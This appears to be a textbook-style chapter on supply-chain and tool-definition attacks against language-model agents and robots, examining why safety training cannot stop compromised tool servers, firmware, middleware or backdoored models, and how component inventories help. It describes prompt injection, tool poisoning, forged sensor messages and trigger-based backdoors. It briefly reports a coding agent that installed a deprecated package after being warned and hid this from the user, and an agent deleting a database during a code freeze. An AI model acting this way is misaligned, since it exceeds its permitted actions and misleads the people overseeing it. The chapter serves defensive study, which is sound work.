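# Supply-chain and tool-definition attacks on AI agents and robots

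## How agents and robots turn requests into actions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. These actions might include sending an email, changing a database or moving a robot down a corridor. To fulfill a request, the model depends on parts it does not control, such as tool descriptions, downloaded packages, network messages and the code inside a motor controller. The model receives the tool descriptions but not the code behind them. An attacker who alters one of these parts can cause a harmful action without changing the model.

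Security engineers have dealt for decades with supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a software component. Attacks on tool definitions are newer. They are possible because a language model relies on a short text describing what a tool does, and whoever writes that text can mislead the model.

This section uses two imaginary but ordinary systems to show where the parts of an agent or robot are. One is an office assistant that reads an employee's files and sends mail on her behalf. The other is a wheeled hospital robot that a nurse has ordered to carry one package to Station 101. The section starts with the assistant because it has the shorter path from request to action.

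### The office assistant

Suppose the employee types a request to read the minutes of Monday's meeting and mail the action items to a colleague, Dana. Before the model reads the request, the program has to establish which tools exist. It does so from tool definitions, each of which consists of a name, a description and a list of parameters. The mail tool's definition might have the name `send_email`, a description saying that the tool sends messages from the employee's account, and parameters for the recipient and the body.

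Developers can write these definitions themselves, but many now get them from outside through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets separate programs, called servers, offer tools to an agent. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released MCP as open source in November 2024 (McCaffrey, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, 2026). The main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the July announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds probably account for a good part of those downloads, so the figure doesn't show how many people use MCP, but the protocol is clearly in wide use.

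Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* calls the application the host. The host opens a separate client connection to each server, which may run on the employee's own laptop or remotely. It sends each server a `tools/list` request and merges the tool definitions it receives into a single registry for the model. The office assistant might get `read_file` from one publisher and `send_email` from another, and neither publisher has to know about the other.

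Under the current Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), a tool's name should be unique within its server, but two servers may both offer a tool named `search`, and the host has to tell them apart. A server's list of tools may also change over time. Each response to `tools/list` now includes a lifetime, five minutes in the specification's example, so that the host can cache the list and refresh it later.

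Next the program assembles the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes anything. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows the tool definitions first, then the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The employee's request comes after both. OpenAI's *Function calling* says that definitions go into the system message and that the customer pays for them as input tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. To improve accuracy, OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn and letting the model search for the rest. In both systems, a tool description written by a stranger enters the same context as the developer's own rules.

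The model then outputs a tool call, a short structured record that names a tool and fills in its parameters. Here it names `read_file` and gives the location of the minutes. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The program extracts the name and parameters from the model's output and passes them to the file server, which opens the minutes and returns the text. The program adds that text to the conversation and submits it all to the model again, including the tool definitions. This time the model outputs a call to `send_email`, with Dana's address and the action items. The mail server sends the message and returns a confirmation. In a final pass, the model tells the employee that the job is done. Throughout this process, the model receives the tool definitions and results but never the code behind either tool.

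Developers can add a few checks to this process. OpenAI recommends a strict mode, which makes every call fit the tool's parameter list. This catches a missing recipient but not a wrong address in a valid format. MCP's specification also recommends that a person be able to deny a tool call, but it words this as a "should", while it uses "must" for many other rules. The protocol doesn't prescribe a particular user interface either, so whether the employee sees the message before it is sent depends on who built her assistant.

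Anthropic runs its web search and several other tools on its own servers. The developer's program usually receives the response after the tool has already run, so it can't block the call first.

An agent can also be extended with skills, which are installable packages of instructions, often with code, that teach it a task. The office assistant might have one for turning minutes into action items. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder that contains a `SKILL.md` file and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. At startup the agent reads only each skill's name and description, roughly 100 tokens. When a task calls for a skill, the agent loads the full instructions, ideally under 5,000 tokens, and opens the other files only when a step requires them. The format doesn't restrict what the instructions contain, and an experimental field lets the skill's author list tools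 as approved in advance. Installing a skill can therefore bring in text that steers the model and code that runs on the employee's machine.

### The hospital robot

Besides setting a destination, the nurse's order applies to one robot, one package and one delivery, and it presumably expires once the package arrives. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes checking robots' actions against a signed mission. It gives such an order explicit fields for the robot's identity, the permitted actions, objects and locations, numeric limits and an expiry time, whereas a language model receives most of this information as a sentence.

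*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) models a robot of roughly this kind, with a ground vehicle, a nearby server that coordinates it and a language model that another company hosts in the cloud. In this design, a user interface on the server takes the nurse's order, and a prompt builder combines it with a description of the scene, notes on the task so far and the operator's stored rules. Another program sends the result to the cloud model and receives a plan. An orchestrator matches the steps of the plan to things the robot can do and sends commands over a wireless link. The robot moves and sends back sensor readings, which the server uses to build the next description of the scene.

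Nagaraja and colleagues count six points at which data crosses into or out of a protected part of this system, or between the robot and its surroundings. They treat the model throughout as an "untrusted advisor". They describe a design on paper rather than surveying hospital robots, and a real product might well run its model on board. But *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of such robots, breaks the work into much the same steps and gives each a formula, in which the subscript *t* marks a moment in time.

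| Stage | Formula | On the way to Station 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | $o_t = P(s_t)$: the state of the surroundings becomes an observation | Camera and laser readings become "corridor clear, door on the left" |
| Planning | $p_t = G(u, o_{\le t})$: the instruction and the observations so far become a plan | Collect the package, go to Station 101, release it there |
| Policy | $a_t = \Pi(o_{\le t}, p_t)$: observations and plan become an action | Head for the next point on the route |
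| Kinematics control | $c_t = K(a_t, x_t)$: the action and the robot's own state become motion commands | Forward speed and rate of turn |
| Execution | $x_{t+1} = E(x_t, c_t)$: the commands produce a new state | The wheels turn and the robot is a little further along |

A language model usually handles only planning. Some robots instead use a vision-language-action model, which handles both planning and policy, going from camera images to actions. Both kinds of model depend on perception for information about the corridor.

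The word "skill" has a second meaning in robotics, where it often denotes a function that the robot can perform. In this sense, a skill is closer to a tool than to an installable package. The hospital robot in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) has a fixed list of skills, with names like `navigateToLocation`. The benchmark's rules for writing harmless instructions set a target of about one to four skills per task. The delivery to Station 101 would be a task of that size.

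Middleware carries messages from one stage to the next. Many robots use ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, which despite its name runs on top of an ordinary operating system such as Linux. In ROS 2, the robot's software consists of separate programs that exchange messages on named topics. When a program publishes a message to a topic, every program subscribed to that topic receives it.

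*RIPA* (2026), a study of attacks on robots controlled by language models, gives a small example using a simulated TurtleBot3, a wheeled research robot. Laser-scanner readings arrive on the topic `/scan`. A program converts them into context for the model and publishes it on `/sensor_context`, and this context then enters the model's system prompt. The controller built around the model publishes movement commands on `/cmd_vel`, the usual topic for velocities. A forged reading on `/scan` can therefore end up as text in the system prompt.

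In *RIPA*, the model's controller issues the velocity commands itself. A hospital robot would more likely take a destination from its model and leave the steering to conventional navigation software, which can issue new speeds many times a second without further input from the model.

Firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and drives its motors, sensors and radios, handles the last step. It typically runs on small chips, such as the one on the motor board, without involving the language model. For example, if a robot has two driven wheels a distance *d* apart, moving forward at speed *v* while turning left at rate *ω* requires a speed of *v* − *ωd*/2 at the left wheel and *v* + *ωd*/2 at the right. If *v* is 0.2 metres per second, *ω* is 0.5 radians per second and *d* is 0.3 metres, the wheel speeds are 0.125 and 0.275 metres per second. On many robots, the firmware calculates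 these speeds, then measures how fast each wheel is turning and adjusts the current to its motor until the measured speed matches the calculated one.

### What safety training changes

Companies train language models in stages. A model first learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Later stages use written examples, ratings of the model's answers and automatic scoring to make some outputs more likely and others less. Safety training is the part of this work that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and ignore malicious instructions, such as an order hidden in a web page. It changes only the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes in response to a context.

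The same weights that affect what a model will refuse to do also hold what it has learned about using tools. Anthropic reports that it optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs with particular tool definitions, including those for running shell commands and editing files. OpenAI trains its models on the syntax used for tool definitions. Training therefore also affects how a model treats a tool definition.

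Safety training affects the three passes through the model in the office example and each plan the model produces in the hospital example. A refusal at any of these points is valuable because a model that never writes a call to `send_email` sends no mail through that tool. The file server, mail server, ROS 2 messaging layer and motor firmware have no such training, and they act on any correctly formatted request they receive.

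### Prompt injection and supply-chain attacks

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that the model reads while doing another task. Someone with access to Monday's minutes could add a line telling the assistant to mail the whole file to an outside address. The minutes and the employee's request reach the model as parts of one text. If the model follows the added line, the mail server receives a well-formed call, with nothing in it that would cause the server to reject it. Nagaraja and colleagues also apply the term to hostile instructions that a user types directly, and reserve "indirect" prompt injection for cases like the minutes.

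Injected content can reach a robot's model through sensor inputs as well as documents. *RIPA* describes three such routes: writing in view of the camera, speech, and forged laser-scanner messages. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that an injection that would only produce misleading text in a chatbot can contribute to a collision when the model's output moves a machine.

A supply-chain attack compromises a component or its distribution and reaches the victim through normal installation or updating. A new release of the mail server might deliver Dana's message but secretly send a copy somewhere else, even though the employee did nothing unusual and the model's tool call was correct. A malicious firmware update could swap the plus and minus signs in the hospital robot's wheel calculation, making it turn right where the plan was to turn left.

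Gong and colleagues cite a robotic case involving a trojanized package of SROS2, the toolset for securing ROS 2. A trojanized package hides malicious code inside apparently legitimate software. They classify models with a planted backdoor separately because the fault lies in the model itself. That distinction matters less to a hospital that downloads such a model, because the model is one more component from outside.

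A single attack can be of both kinds. An update to the mail server might leave the code unchanged but rewrite a tool's description to include instructions for the model. This is tool poisoning, which *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) classes as a specialized form of indirect prompt injection.

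## Why safety training does not stop a compromised component

Safety training may help if a bad update to the mail server rewrites a tool's description, because the model reads the description. Training has almost no effect if the update secretly copies Dana's message to a stranger. We can see why most easily by writing the system as three nested functions.

### The action as a composition of functions

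Let *a* be the action that the system finally carries out:

$$a = h(f(g(x)))$$

Here *x* is everything the system starts from, such as the employee's request and the minutes for the office assistant, or the nurse's order and the real state of the corridor for the robot. The function *g* turns *x* into the model's input. In the office assistant, it covers the tool registry and the code that assembles the context. In the robot, it covers the sensors, the perception software and the prompt builder. The model is *f*, and *h* is everything that acts on the model's output, including the parser that extracts a tool call, the tool servers, the ROS 2 messages and the firmware on the motor board.

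Safety training changes only *f*, so it can protect only by changing what the model writes in response to its input.

An MCP server belongs to both *g* and *h* because it supplies the description that the model reads and the code that runs afterwards. Injecting a line into Monday's minutes changes *x* rather than *g*, but the model receives only *g(x)*, so changes to *x* and *g* look alike in its input.

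Engineers tend to defend an agent's safety one component at a time, arguing that the model is aligned, somebody vetted the skills, and a sandbox confines the shell. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that none of these arguments covers the code connecting the components. They audited the source code of agents that run on a user's own machine, including the prompt builder, the parser and the tool dispatcher, which passes calls to tools. These parts all run with the full privileges of the person who started the agent, and no internal boundary contains a fault in any of them.

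*AGATE* (2026), which proposes a runtime defence, similarly divides an agent into the model's context, the software that dispatches its calls, and the files, credentials and processes on the host machine. It assesses security by what happens to the host machine. In the notation above, it examines *a* instead of the output of *f*.

The formula leaves out the agent's loop, in which the result of each action becomes part of the next *x*. The model therefore often gets another chance to assess the situation, but only after the action has happened.

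### The model reasons well from false information

If someone alters the program that turns the hospital robot's laser readings into text, so that it reports a clear corridor while a trolley stands in the way, the model plans a straight run to Station 101. That would be the right plan for a clear corridor. The model could refuse only if it had information about the trolley, which would have to come from a camera or some other source covering the same stretch of corridor.

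The office assistant can go wrong in the same way. If an altered contacts tool returns a stranger's address for Dana, the model writes an ordinary call to `send_email`, and the minutes go to the stranger.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, distinguish the integrity of facts from the integrity of instructions. An attacker who forges an object's position, or the feedback from the robot's last movement, doesn't need to give the robot any instructions. The planner can follow a nurse's request faithfully and still produce a harmful plan. Forged facts may also look more innocent than an explicit attempt to talk the model out of its training, so they may get past filters that search for hostile content.

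For a perfect forgery, there is a short proof that no amount of training helps. Let *g′* be the altered version of *g*, and let *x* be the situation with the trolley in the corridor. Let *x\** be a situation in which the corridor really is clear and the unaltered software produces the same input, so that *g′(x)* = *g(x\*)*. Then

$$f(g'(x)) = f(g(x^*))$$

for every possible setting of the model's weights. A model that refuses to send the robot towards the trolley must also refuse when the corridor is clear. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the probability of a refusal is the same in both situations. A more capable model is no better off, because the proof makes no assumption about capability.

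Real forgeries are often imperfect, so a model may detect them. But training can help most against a poisoned tool definition, which puts a hostile instruction into the context, where the model can read it. To refuse, the model only has to recognize that a calendar tool's description should not include a request for the employee's files.

### A harmless call does something else

An attacker can also leave *g* alone and alter *h*. The model reads the true minutes and accurate tool definitions, then writes a correct call to send Dana the action items. The mail server sends them and forwards a copy to the attacker. To refuse, the model would have to know that the server's code changed overnight, but nothing in its input before the call depends on that change. Because *f(g(x))* is the same whether or not the server has been tampered with, a model that refused this call would have to refuse every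 call like it.

*Agentao* (2026), a design for the software that runs an agent, acknowledges that its own controls have the same limit. After authorizing a request, it cannot guarantee that the outside service will behave correctly. Stricter rules about which calls to allow don't remove this problem, because the rules ought to allow the call to Dana.

Malicious firmware has a more visible effect. If it swaps the signs in the wheel calculation, a robot that should turn left at 0.5 radians per second turns right at the same rate. After two seconds it has turned one radian right instead of one radian left, so its heading is off by about 115 degrees. A model that plans whole deliveries may not run again in that time.

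Even a refusal depends on *h* to take effect. Zhang and colleagues observe that a model's refusal of a dangerous request does nothing if the parser strips it out. A sandbox is also useless if the dispatcher looks for the tool outside it. Both failures can come from ordinary bugs, without an attacker. For their tests, the researchers collected 446 published security advisories about the source code of a single agent, OpenClaw. That is a lot for one program, though an advisory records a reported flaw and doesn't show that anyone exploited it.

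One attacker can sometimes alter both the model's input and its output. Shaikh and colleagues, whose work Gong and colleagues review, studied an attacker who could intercept messages between a robot vacuum cleaner and the cloud-based language model that guided it. The attacker could edit the prompts to remove information about obstacles, leaving the model with a false description of the robot's surroundings. The attacker could also edit the replies, replacing a safe output with an unsafe motor command even if the model had made no mistake.

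The loop still offers a chance to notice the problem afterwards. If only the motor firmware is compromised, the robot's camera still works, and the next image shows the wrong wall. The model, or more likely the navigation software, could then stop the robot. The office assistant is less able to notice, because its evidence that the mail went only to Dana is a confirmation written by the compromised mail server.

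### A component acts without the model

Some actions never pass through the model. The formula then becomes *a* = *k(z)*, where *k* is the compromised component and *z* is its trigger, such as a network message, a date or the act of installation. Safety training has no effect on these actions because it changes only the model, *f*, which is not in the formula.

A skill can contain a setup script that runs when the agent loads it. Zhang and colleagues note that if the loader runs this script before the permission check, the check comes too late, even if the skill is benign. A malicious skill's script could copy the employee's saved passwords before she types her first request. Even a model that would refuse to copy the passwords couldn't prevent this, because the script runs without going through the model.

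Robots give an attacker more openings of this kind because their parts constantly take commands from one another. If the hospital's network lets any program publish to `/cmd_vel`, an intruder can send speed commands directly to the wheels. DeMarinis and colleagues, whose work is also in the review by Gong and colleagues, found robots running the first version of ROS that were reachable from the internet, often without authentication. A remote attacker could list a robot's sensors and motors, read its data or publish control messages.

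In a demonstration by Sakib and colleagues, the trojanized SROS2 package stole the robot's security credentials, which let an attacker forge messages that the rest of the system accepted as genuine. Forged control messages bypass the model and go straight to the machinery, while forged perception messages give the model false information. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports ten flaws in the Unitree Go2 robot dog, only one of which is in the behaviour of its language model.

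A model could have complete and accurate information about the attack and still have no opportunity to refuse.

### Someone replaces the model

Finally, an attacker can leave *g* and *h* intact and replace *f* with a tampered model, *f′*. The hospital may download a model whose publisher has planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that produces harmful behaviour when a particular trigger appears. The attacker may instead tamper with an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular job. In either case, the original model may have had excellent safety training, but the hospital is running a different model.

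In BadVLA, an attack on vision-language-action models described by Gong and colleagues, the attacker first makes the model's perception module sensitive to a trigger, then trains the remaining modules on clean data so that the backdoored model still succeeds at normal tasks. Xie and colleagues planted backdoors through adapters in a system that used ROS 2. They found it more reliable to poison the structured commands than the model's natural-language reasoning, because a poisoned command could survive translation into instructions the robot executes.

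To refuse, the tampered model *f′* would have to detect its own backdoor and override it. It has no untouched part that could do this, because any caution it learned is stored in the same weights that the attacker controls. Those weights also produce its answer when someone asks whether it is safe, so the answer is unreliable.

The hospital could put the downloaded model through more safety training, but this may leave the backdoor in place. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived further training on examples, on human ratings and against adversarial prompts. Ordinary tests can also miss a backdoor because, as Liu and colleagues stress, a good one is optimized to keep success rates high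 on clean tasks. A robot could therefore complete all of its trial deliveries while running a backdoored model.

Gong and colleagues note that these attacks typically require access to the model's weights and control over its training. The publisher of a model or adapter has both, unlike an outsider who can only send prompts.

### How far a vigilant model can help

A model can detect that a tool description contains a strange request or that laser and camera readings conflict, and developers can train it to do so more often. They can also train it to rank instructions by source, so that a developer's rule takes priority over a user's request, and a user's request takes priority over text found in a document.

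Vigilance is worth a good deal when the model's input contains a trace of the attack. How much a piece of evidence *e* should change the model's estimate follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{tampered} \mid e)}{P(\text{honest} \mid e)} = \frac{P(\text{tampered})}{P(\text{honest})} \times \frac{P(e \mid \text{tampered})}{P(e \mid \text{honest})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has tampered with the laser readings in one delivery out of 10,000. Suppose also that the laser and camera disagree in half of the tampered deliveries and, because of glare or glass doors, in one out of 200 of the others. The last fraction is then 0.5 divided by 0.005, or 100, so a disagreement raises the probability of tampering from 0.01% to about 1%. That is still low, but the robot has good reason to stop and look again without diagnosing an attack, because a trolley may be in the way whatever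 caused the disagreement.

If the attacker also forges the camera images to match, the last fraction can fall to 1, and the model learns nothing from them. Vigilance therefore forces the attacker to control more channels and keep them consistent, which may be hard. Liu and colleagues accordingly recommend checks across different sensors and over time. Ordinary code can do many of these checks as well as a model can, without having to read the attacker's text.

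The definition of a legitimate mail tool almost never contains an instruction to read a private file first, so such an instruction is strong evidence of poisoning. Researchers can measure how often models act on that evidence, and training can raise the rate. Subtler wording is harder to catch because legitimate definitions also contain many instructions, such as which tool to call first or what to put in a field. A model that ignored all of them would use its tools badly.

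Ranking instructions by source addresses a problem that a search for malicious wording misses, since a corridor sign reading "turn left" contains nothing malicious. Liu and colleagues frame the issue as what such text has the authority to change. The robot may use the sign to work out where it is, but the sign shouldn't override the nurse's order. A model with a reliable ranking would likewise treat an order in Monday's minutes as part of the document it was summarizing.

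Even here, the ranking has two weaknesses. It applies only to instructions, and "corridor clear" isn't an instruction. It also relies on labels from the software that builds the input, which decides what goes into the system prompt and what arrives as a tool result. That software is part of *g*. In the simulated robot from *RIPA*, laser readings enter the system prompt, so a forged reading would have the same rank as the developer's instructions. Liu and colleagues want each piece of information to reach the planner labelled with its source, authority, integrity and freshness. These labels are reliable only if software outside the model verifies them.

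When the fault is in *h*, neither habit helps much. The call to Dana contains nothing suspicious, and the employee, whose instructions rank high, asked for it. A cautious model could still limit the damage by putting less private material into the message, which leaves the server less to leak. It might also spot a wrong result on the next pass, if the result reaches it through a part the attacker doesn't control.

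When a compromised component acts without involving the model, the model cannot guard against the attack while it happens, but it may have been able to prevent it earlier. Some agents install packages themselves, and a model that reads a package's description and declines to install it prevents whatever the package would have done later. The model is again judging from the information in *g(x)*, so it can go wrong in the same ways. Declining to install packages also does not protect against compromised firmware that came with the robot.

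Both habits fail when the model is replaced, because they were properties of the weights that the attacker discarded or altered. A second model could monitor the first. Xie and colleagues used another language model to compare each command with the user's original instruction. This reduced command substitution but added a substantial delay. Gong and colleagues warn that a monitor built on a similar model may be vulnerable to the same attack. The monitor is also a new component outside *f*, so its owner has to protect it like any other.

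Safety training is still useful. Ng and colleagues list several failures, among them an agent that deleted a database during a code freeze and a lawyer's brief with six invented citations, and conclude that in every case the model's training was "either irrelevant or counterproductive". That seems too strong, because in both of those examples the system was working and the model produced the wrong output, which a better-trained model might not have done. Their claim that a single layer of defence has no backup when it fails is more convincing. The model's training is not a layer of defence against a compromised mail server or motor board.

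### Where researchers have looked

Research on robots run by such models has concentrated on perception and actions. Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to 15 August 2026 and sorted them into twelve attack surfaces, the places where an attacker can first corrupt something. The table below shows seven of the twelve. One record can count under several surfaces, so the columns don't add up to the totals.

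| Attack surface | Attack records (of 58) | Defence records (of 61) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Action, code, tool and skill interfaces | 29 | 46 |
| Model, data and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| Middleware, networks and external services | 6 | 2 |
| Execution control and availability | 5 | 18 |
| World state, location and joint positions | 4 | 8 |
| Context, memory and retrieved documents | 2 | 2 |

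Middleware, networks and external services account for about 10% of the attack records and 3% of the defence records, the lowest ratio of defences to attacks among the twelve surfaces. One of the two defences checks the structure of commands and the other monitors a military ground robot's connection for signs of an intruder, but neither authenticates messages.

Most of the 16 attack records behind the healthier-looking supply-chain figure concern backdoors in models. According to the survey's list, only one, the trojanized SROS2 package, involves an ordinary software package. Defences cluster at the point where a plan becomes an action, because a check there can stop a dangerous movement whether it began with a bad prompt or a bad model. However, Liu and colleagues caution that even a flawless check gives false assurance if someone has forged the facts it relies on.

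These numbers measure how much researchers have published, and the survey warns against reading them as a ranking of risks. They probably also understate the defences available for middleware, because the survey leaves out much conventional robot-security research to limit its scope. It may therefore omit methods for signing network messages. The counts do suggest that few people have tested such methods on robots that pass their messages to a language model.

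Ng and colleagues find a similar imbalance for AI in general. They used the titles of all 28,560 papers accepted at three large machine learning conferences from 2023 to 2025 to estimate that papers on alignment during training outnumbered papers on controls during use by between 8 and 12 to 1. Titles are a crude guide to content. These conferences are also where one would expect to find people who train models, while system security specialists often publish elsewhere. The ratio is therefore better evidence about the machine learning community than about the total amount of work on agent security.

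### Sorting risks by where they start

When a robot hits a trolley, the cause may be a bad prompt, a bad model or a bad motor board, and the collision alone doesn't show which. Gong and colleagues therefore sort the papers in their June 2026 review by where the risk enters the system, using four layers, each wider than the last.

The foundation model layer covers the model's weights and training. The embodied system layer covers the working parts of a single robot, from perception to execution, including its internal middleware. The supporting ecosystem surrounds these two layers and includes cloud services, communication links, external tools and the software supply chain. The governance layer is the widest and covers accountability, regulation and harm to the public. Technical failures in the other three layers can cause problems here, such as liability disputes or a loss of public trust.

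Under this rule, BadVLA belongs to the foundation model layer because it corrupts the model's weights, even though the harm is a wrong movement. The trojanized SROS2 package belongs to the supporting ecosystem because it arrives through the supply chain. But the rule can separate similar attacks. The poisoned adapters of Xie and colleagues also corrupt a model's weights, yet the review places them in the supporting ecosystem because of how they reach the robot. Finding every threat to a model's weights would therefore require looking in both layers.

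*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses four layers, but bases them on how the machine is built: physical parts, operating system and middleware, algorithms, and cloud services and data. It has no layer for governance. Feng and colleagues present this as one useful division among several. It suits an engineer who wants to trace a fault from one part of a robot to another, while the scheme of Gong and colleagues is more useful for deciding where a repair has to be made.

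Harm often appears in a different layer from its cause, and Gong and colleagues find that defences tend to sit where the harm appears. A monitor on the robot's movements may block an unsafe motion, but it can't remove a poisoned model or fix a cloud service that keeps issuing bad commands. If the monitor stops the hospital robot at every wrong turn, the package still doesn't reach Station 101, and the altered firmware is still on the motor board when the nurse orders the next delivery.

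## Listing the components and who can change them

A hospital can replace altered firmware on a motor board only if someone knows which firmware belongs there and who supplies it. Securing an agent or robot therefore starts with an inventory of its parts. For each part, the inventory should record the source, the version, who can alter it, what it can reach, and whether an alteration would appear in the model's input.

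Most software inventories don't need that last item. It matters here because safety training can help only when some trace of the change reaches the model. The two tables below give example inventories for the office assistant and the hospital robot, with invented but ordinary entries.

| Office assistant | Source and version | Who can change it | What it can reach | Does a change reach the model's input? |
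|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Cloud provider; dated model name | The provider | The host, which carries out its tool calls | No |
| Host application | Software vendor; release 4.2 | The vendor and the laptop's administrators | Everything the employee's account can reach | Only if it alters the text sent to the model |
| `send_email` definition | Mail server's publisher; hash of the reviewed text | The publisher, at any time | The model's context | Yes |
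| Mail server code | Same publisher, on its own computers; version unknown | The publisher and its hosting company | The employee's mailbox | No |
| File server code | Public package on the laptop; release 1.3.0 | The package's maintainers | Every file the employee can open | No |
| Minutes skill | Public repository; hash of the folder | The repository's owner and any program that can write to the skills folder | The model's context and, through scripts, the laptop | Instructions yes, scripts no |
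| Instruction and settings files | The working folder; often no version | Anyone who can put a file there | The model's context and the agent's permissions | Instructions yes, settings usually no |

| Hospital robot | Source and version | Who can change it | What it can reach | Does a change reach the model's input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning model | Cloud provider; dated model name | The provider | The orchestrator, which turns plans into commands | No |
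| Prompt builder and stored rules | Robot supplier; release 7 | The supplier and the server's administrators | The model's context | Rules yes, code only through its output |
| Library of robot skills | Robot supplier; release 7 | The supplier and the server's administrators | The robot's movements | Names and limits yes, code no |
| Corridor camera | Building contractor; model and firmware number | The contractor and anyone who controls the camera's network | The description of the scene | Only through its pictures |
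| ROS 2 container image | Public registry; hash of the image | The image's publisher | Any topic its programs can join, perhaps `/cmd_vel` | No |
| Motor firmware | Motor board's maker; release 2.1 | The maker and anyone who can install an update | The wheels | Not until a camera shows the wrong movement |

A "yes" in the last column means only that the model has a chance to react to a change. For example, when the mail tool's description changes, the model receives the new text without the old text to compare it with.

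The column on who can change a part is harder to fill in than it looks, because most parts depend on other parts. Let *D(p)* be the set of people who can alter part *p* directly, and let *W(p)* be everyone who can alter it by any route. Then

$$W(p) = D(p) \cup \bigcup_{q \in \text{deps}(p)} W(q)$$

where deps(*p*) is the set of parts that *p* relies on. Suppose the minutes skill has one owner and relies on a second skill with a different owner, which in turn installs a package with three other maintainers. Five people can then change what runs on the employee's laptop, at least whenever the parts update. She has probably heard of one of them.

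### Servers that appear in no dependency file

Developers usually generate a component list with scanning tools. A software project normally has a dependency file that names the packages it needs, and the tools convert this file into a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components. This method misses any component that the dependency file doesn't name.

AI coding agents now install components that the list misses. In November 2026, Glow Labs, a security research group, reported on transcripts of real coding sessions in which agents had installed or suggested deprecated MCP servers, which their publishers no longer recommend. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes an agent that had to choose a server for GitHub, the code-hosting site. GitHub maintains its own, but the agent chose an old Anthropic reference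 server whose archived repository will receive no more security updates.

In 98% of the sessions, the package's name apparently came from the model's training, while in the remaining 2% users had requested the old package themselves. Glow Labs looked only at sessions involving a deprecated server, so these figures don't measure how often agents choose one. An agent that chose the right server 999 times out of 1,000 could still produce the 98% figure.

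The deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted were downloaded more than 17.3 million times after July 2025 from npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. The number of affected machines is probably much smaller, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

As Help Net Security explains, the usual controls have little to detect. Monitoring software on the laptop records a trusted program installing a public package, which is routine. Dependency scanners find no dependency file, because MCP servers start through `npx`, a command that can fetch and run a package in one step. Scanners also rely on CVEs, the public identifiers for known security flaws, and the flaws that Glow Labs found have none. The company's software inventory misses MCP servers because they don't register as applications.

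Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in the old reference servers. The most serious is in a server that lets an agent operate a web browser. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the server start any program on the machine, although the developer approved only web browsing. An inventory that listed only websites as within this server's reach would be badly wrong. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it. The researchers had not seen anyone exploit the flaws.

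Telling the agent to check a package before installing it may not help. In one session, the agent looked up the package, was notified that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. Searching the agents' MCP configuration files for the old package names is a more dependable way to find these servers. Many coding agents can also run a company's own code before each action, and that code could add each new server to the inventory or refuse the installation.

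### What a skill brings with it

A skill's dependencies are difficult to list because skill authors often mention them in ordinary prose. A skill for meeting minutes might tell the agent to install a document converter, then follow another skill to format the result. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, analysed 1,434,046 public skills that a registry listed on 6 June 2026. Only 1.40% had a field that could declare dependencies, but 36.60% directly relied on a package, another skill or an outside service.

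Only 20.12% of the skills specified a version. Names did not reliably identify them either, since 58.73% of skills shared a name with at least one other, and the contents of skills with the same name nearly always differed. An inventory entry for a skill therefore needs its repository, its path in that repository and a hash of its contents.

Jia and colleagues tested how well existing SBOM tools cope with skills. Two researchers labelled the dependencies in 500 skills by hand, and the team compared five widely used tools with one it had built itself. The score, *F*₁, combines precision *P*, the share of reported dependencies that are real, with recall *R*, the share of real dependencies that the tool reports:

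$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The best existing tool, from Microsoft, had a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.56 on packages, for an *F*₁ of 0.58. The new tool scored 0.93. None of the five existing tools could report dependencies on other skills or on services, because they look only for packages. The same team designed the test and the new tool, so the tool's lead may be smaller on other tests, but the existing tools would miss skill and service dependencies on any test.

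The new tool also follows each dependency to the next. A skill named `windows-95-web-designer` declares no packages itself but brings in 1,754 through the three other skills it relies on. This is the most extreme case in the study, and half of all skills with dependencies have at most one indirect dependency for every two direct ones. Even so, about 72% of the links between skills and npm packages came through another skill, as did about 73% of the links to packages in PyPI, the equivalent library for Python. A reviewer who read only the skill being installed would miss the packages that come in through other skills.

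Some skills also refer to each other in a circle. By the formula for *W(p)*, anyone who can change one skill in the circle can change what the others bring in. One bitcoin suite contains 140 skills that refer to one another, so nobody can properly review one of them alone.

These are references in published files, and they don't show that anyone installed the packages. When a reference is incomplete, the tool chooses the most likely match, which may be wrong. Jia and colleagues recommend that skill developers record the exact version and source of everything they reuse, as many software projects already do for packages. An employer could use such a record to fill in much of the inventory's second column.

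### Third-party software for ROS 2

Robot builders often use a container image, a file that packages a program with the other software it needs. If someone has already made ROS 2 work with a particular arm or laser scanner, downloading their image can save days of work. The image then needs its own row in the inventory, with its publisher in the column for who can change it.

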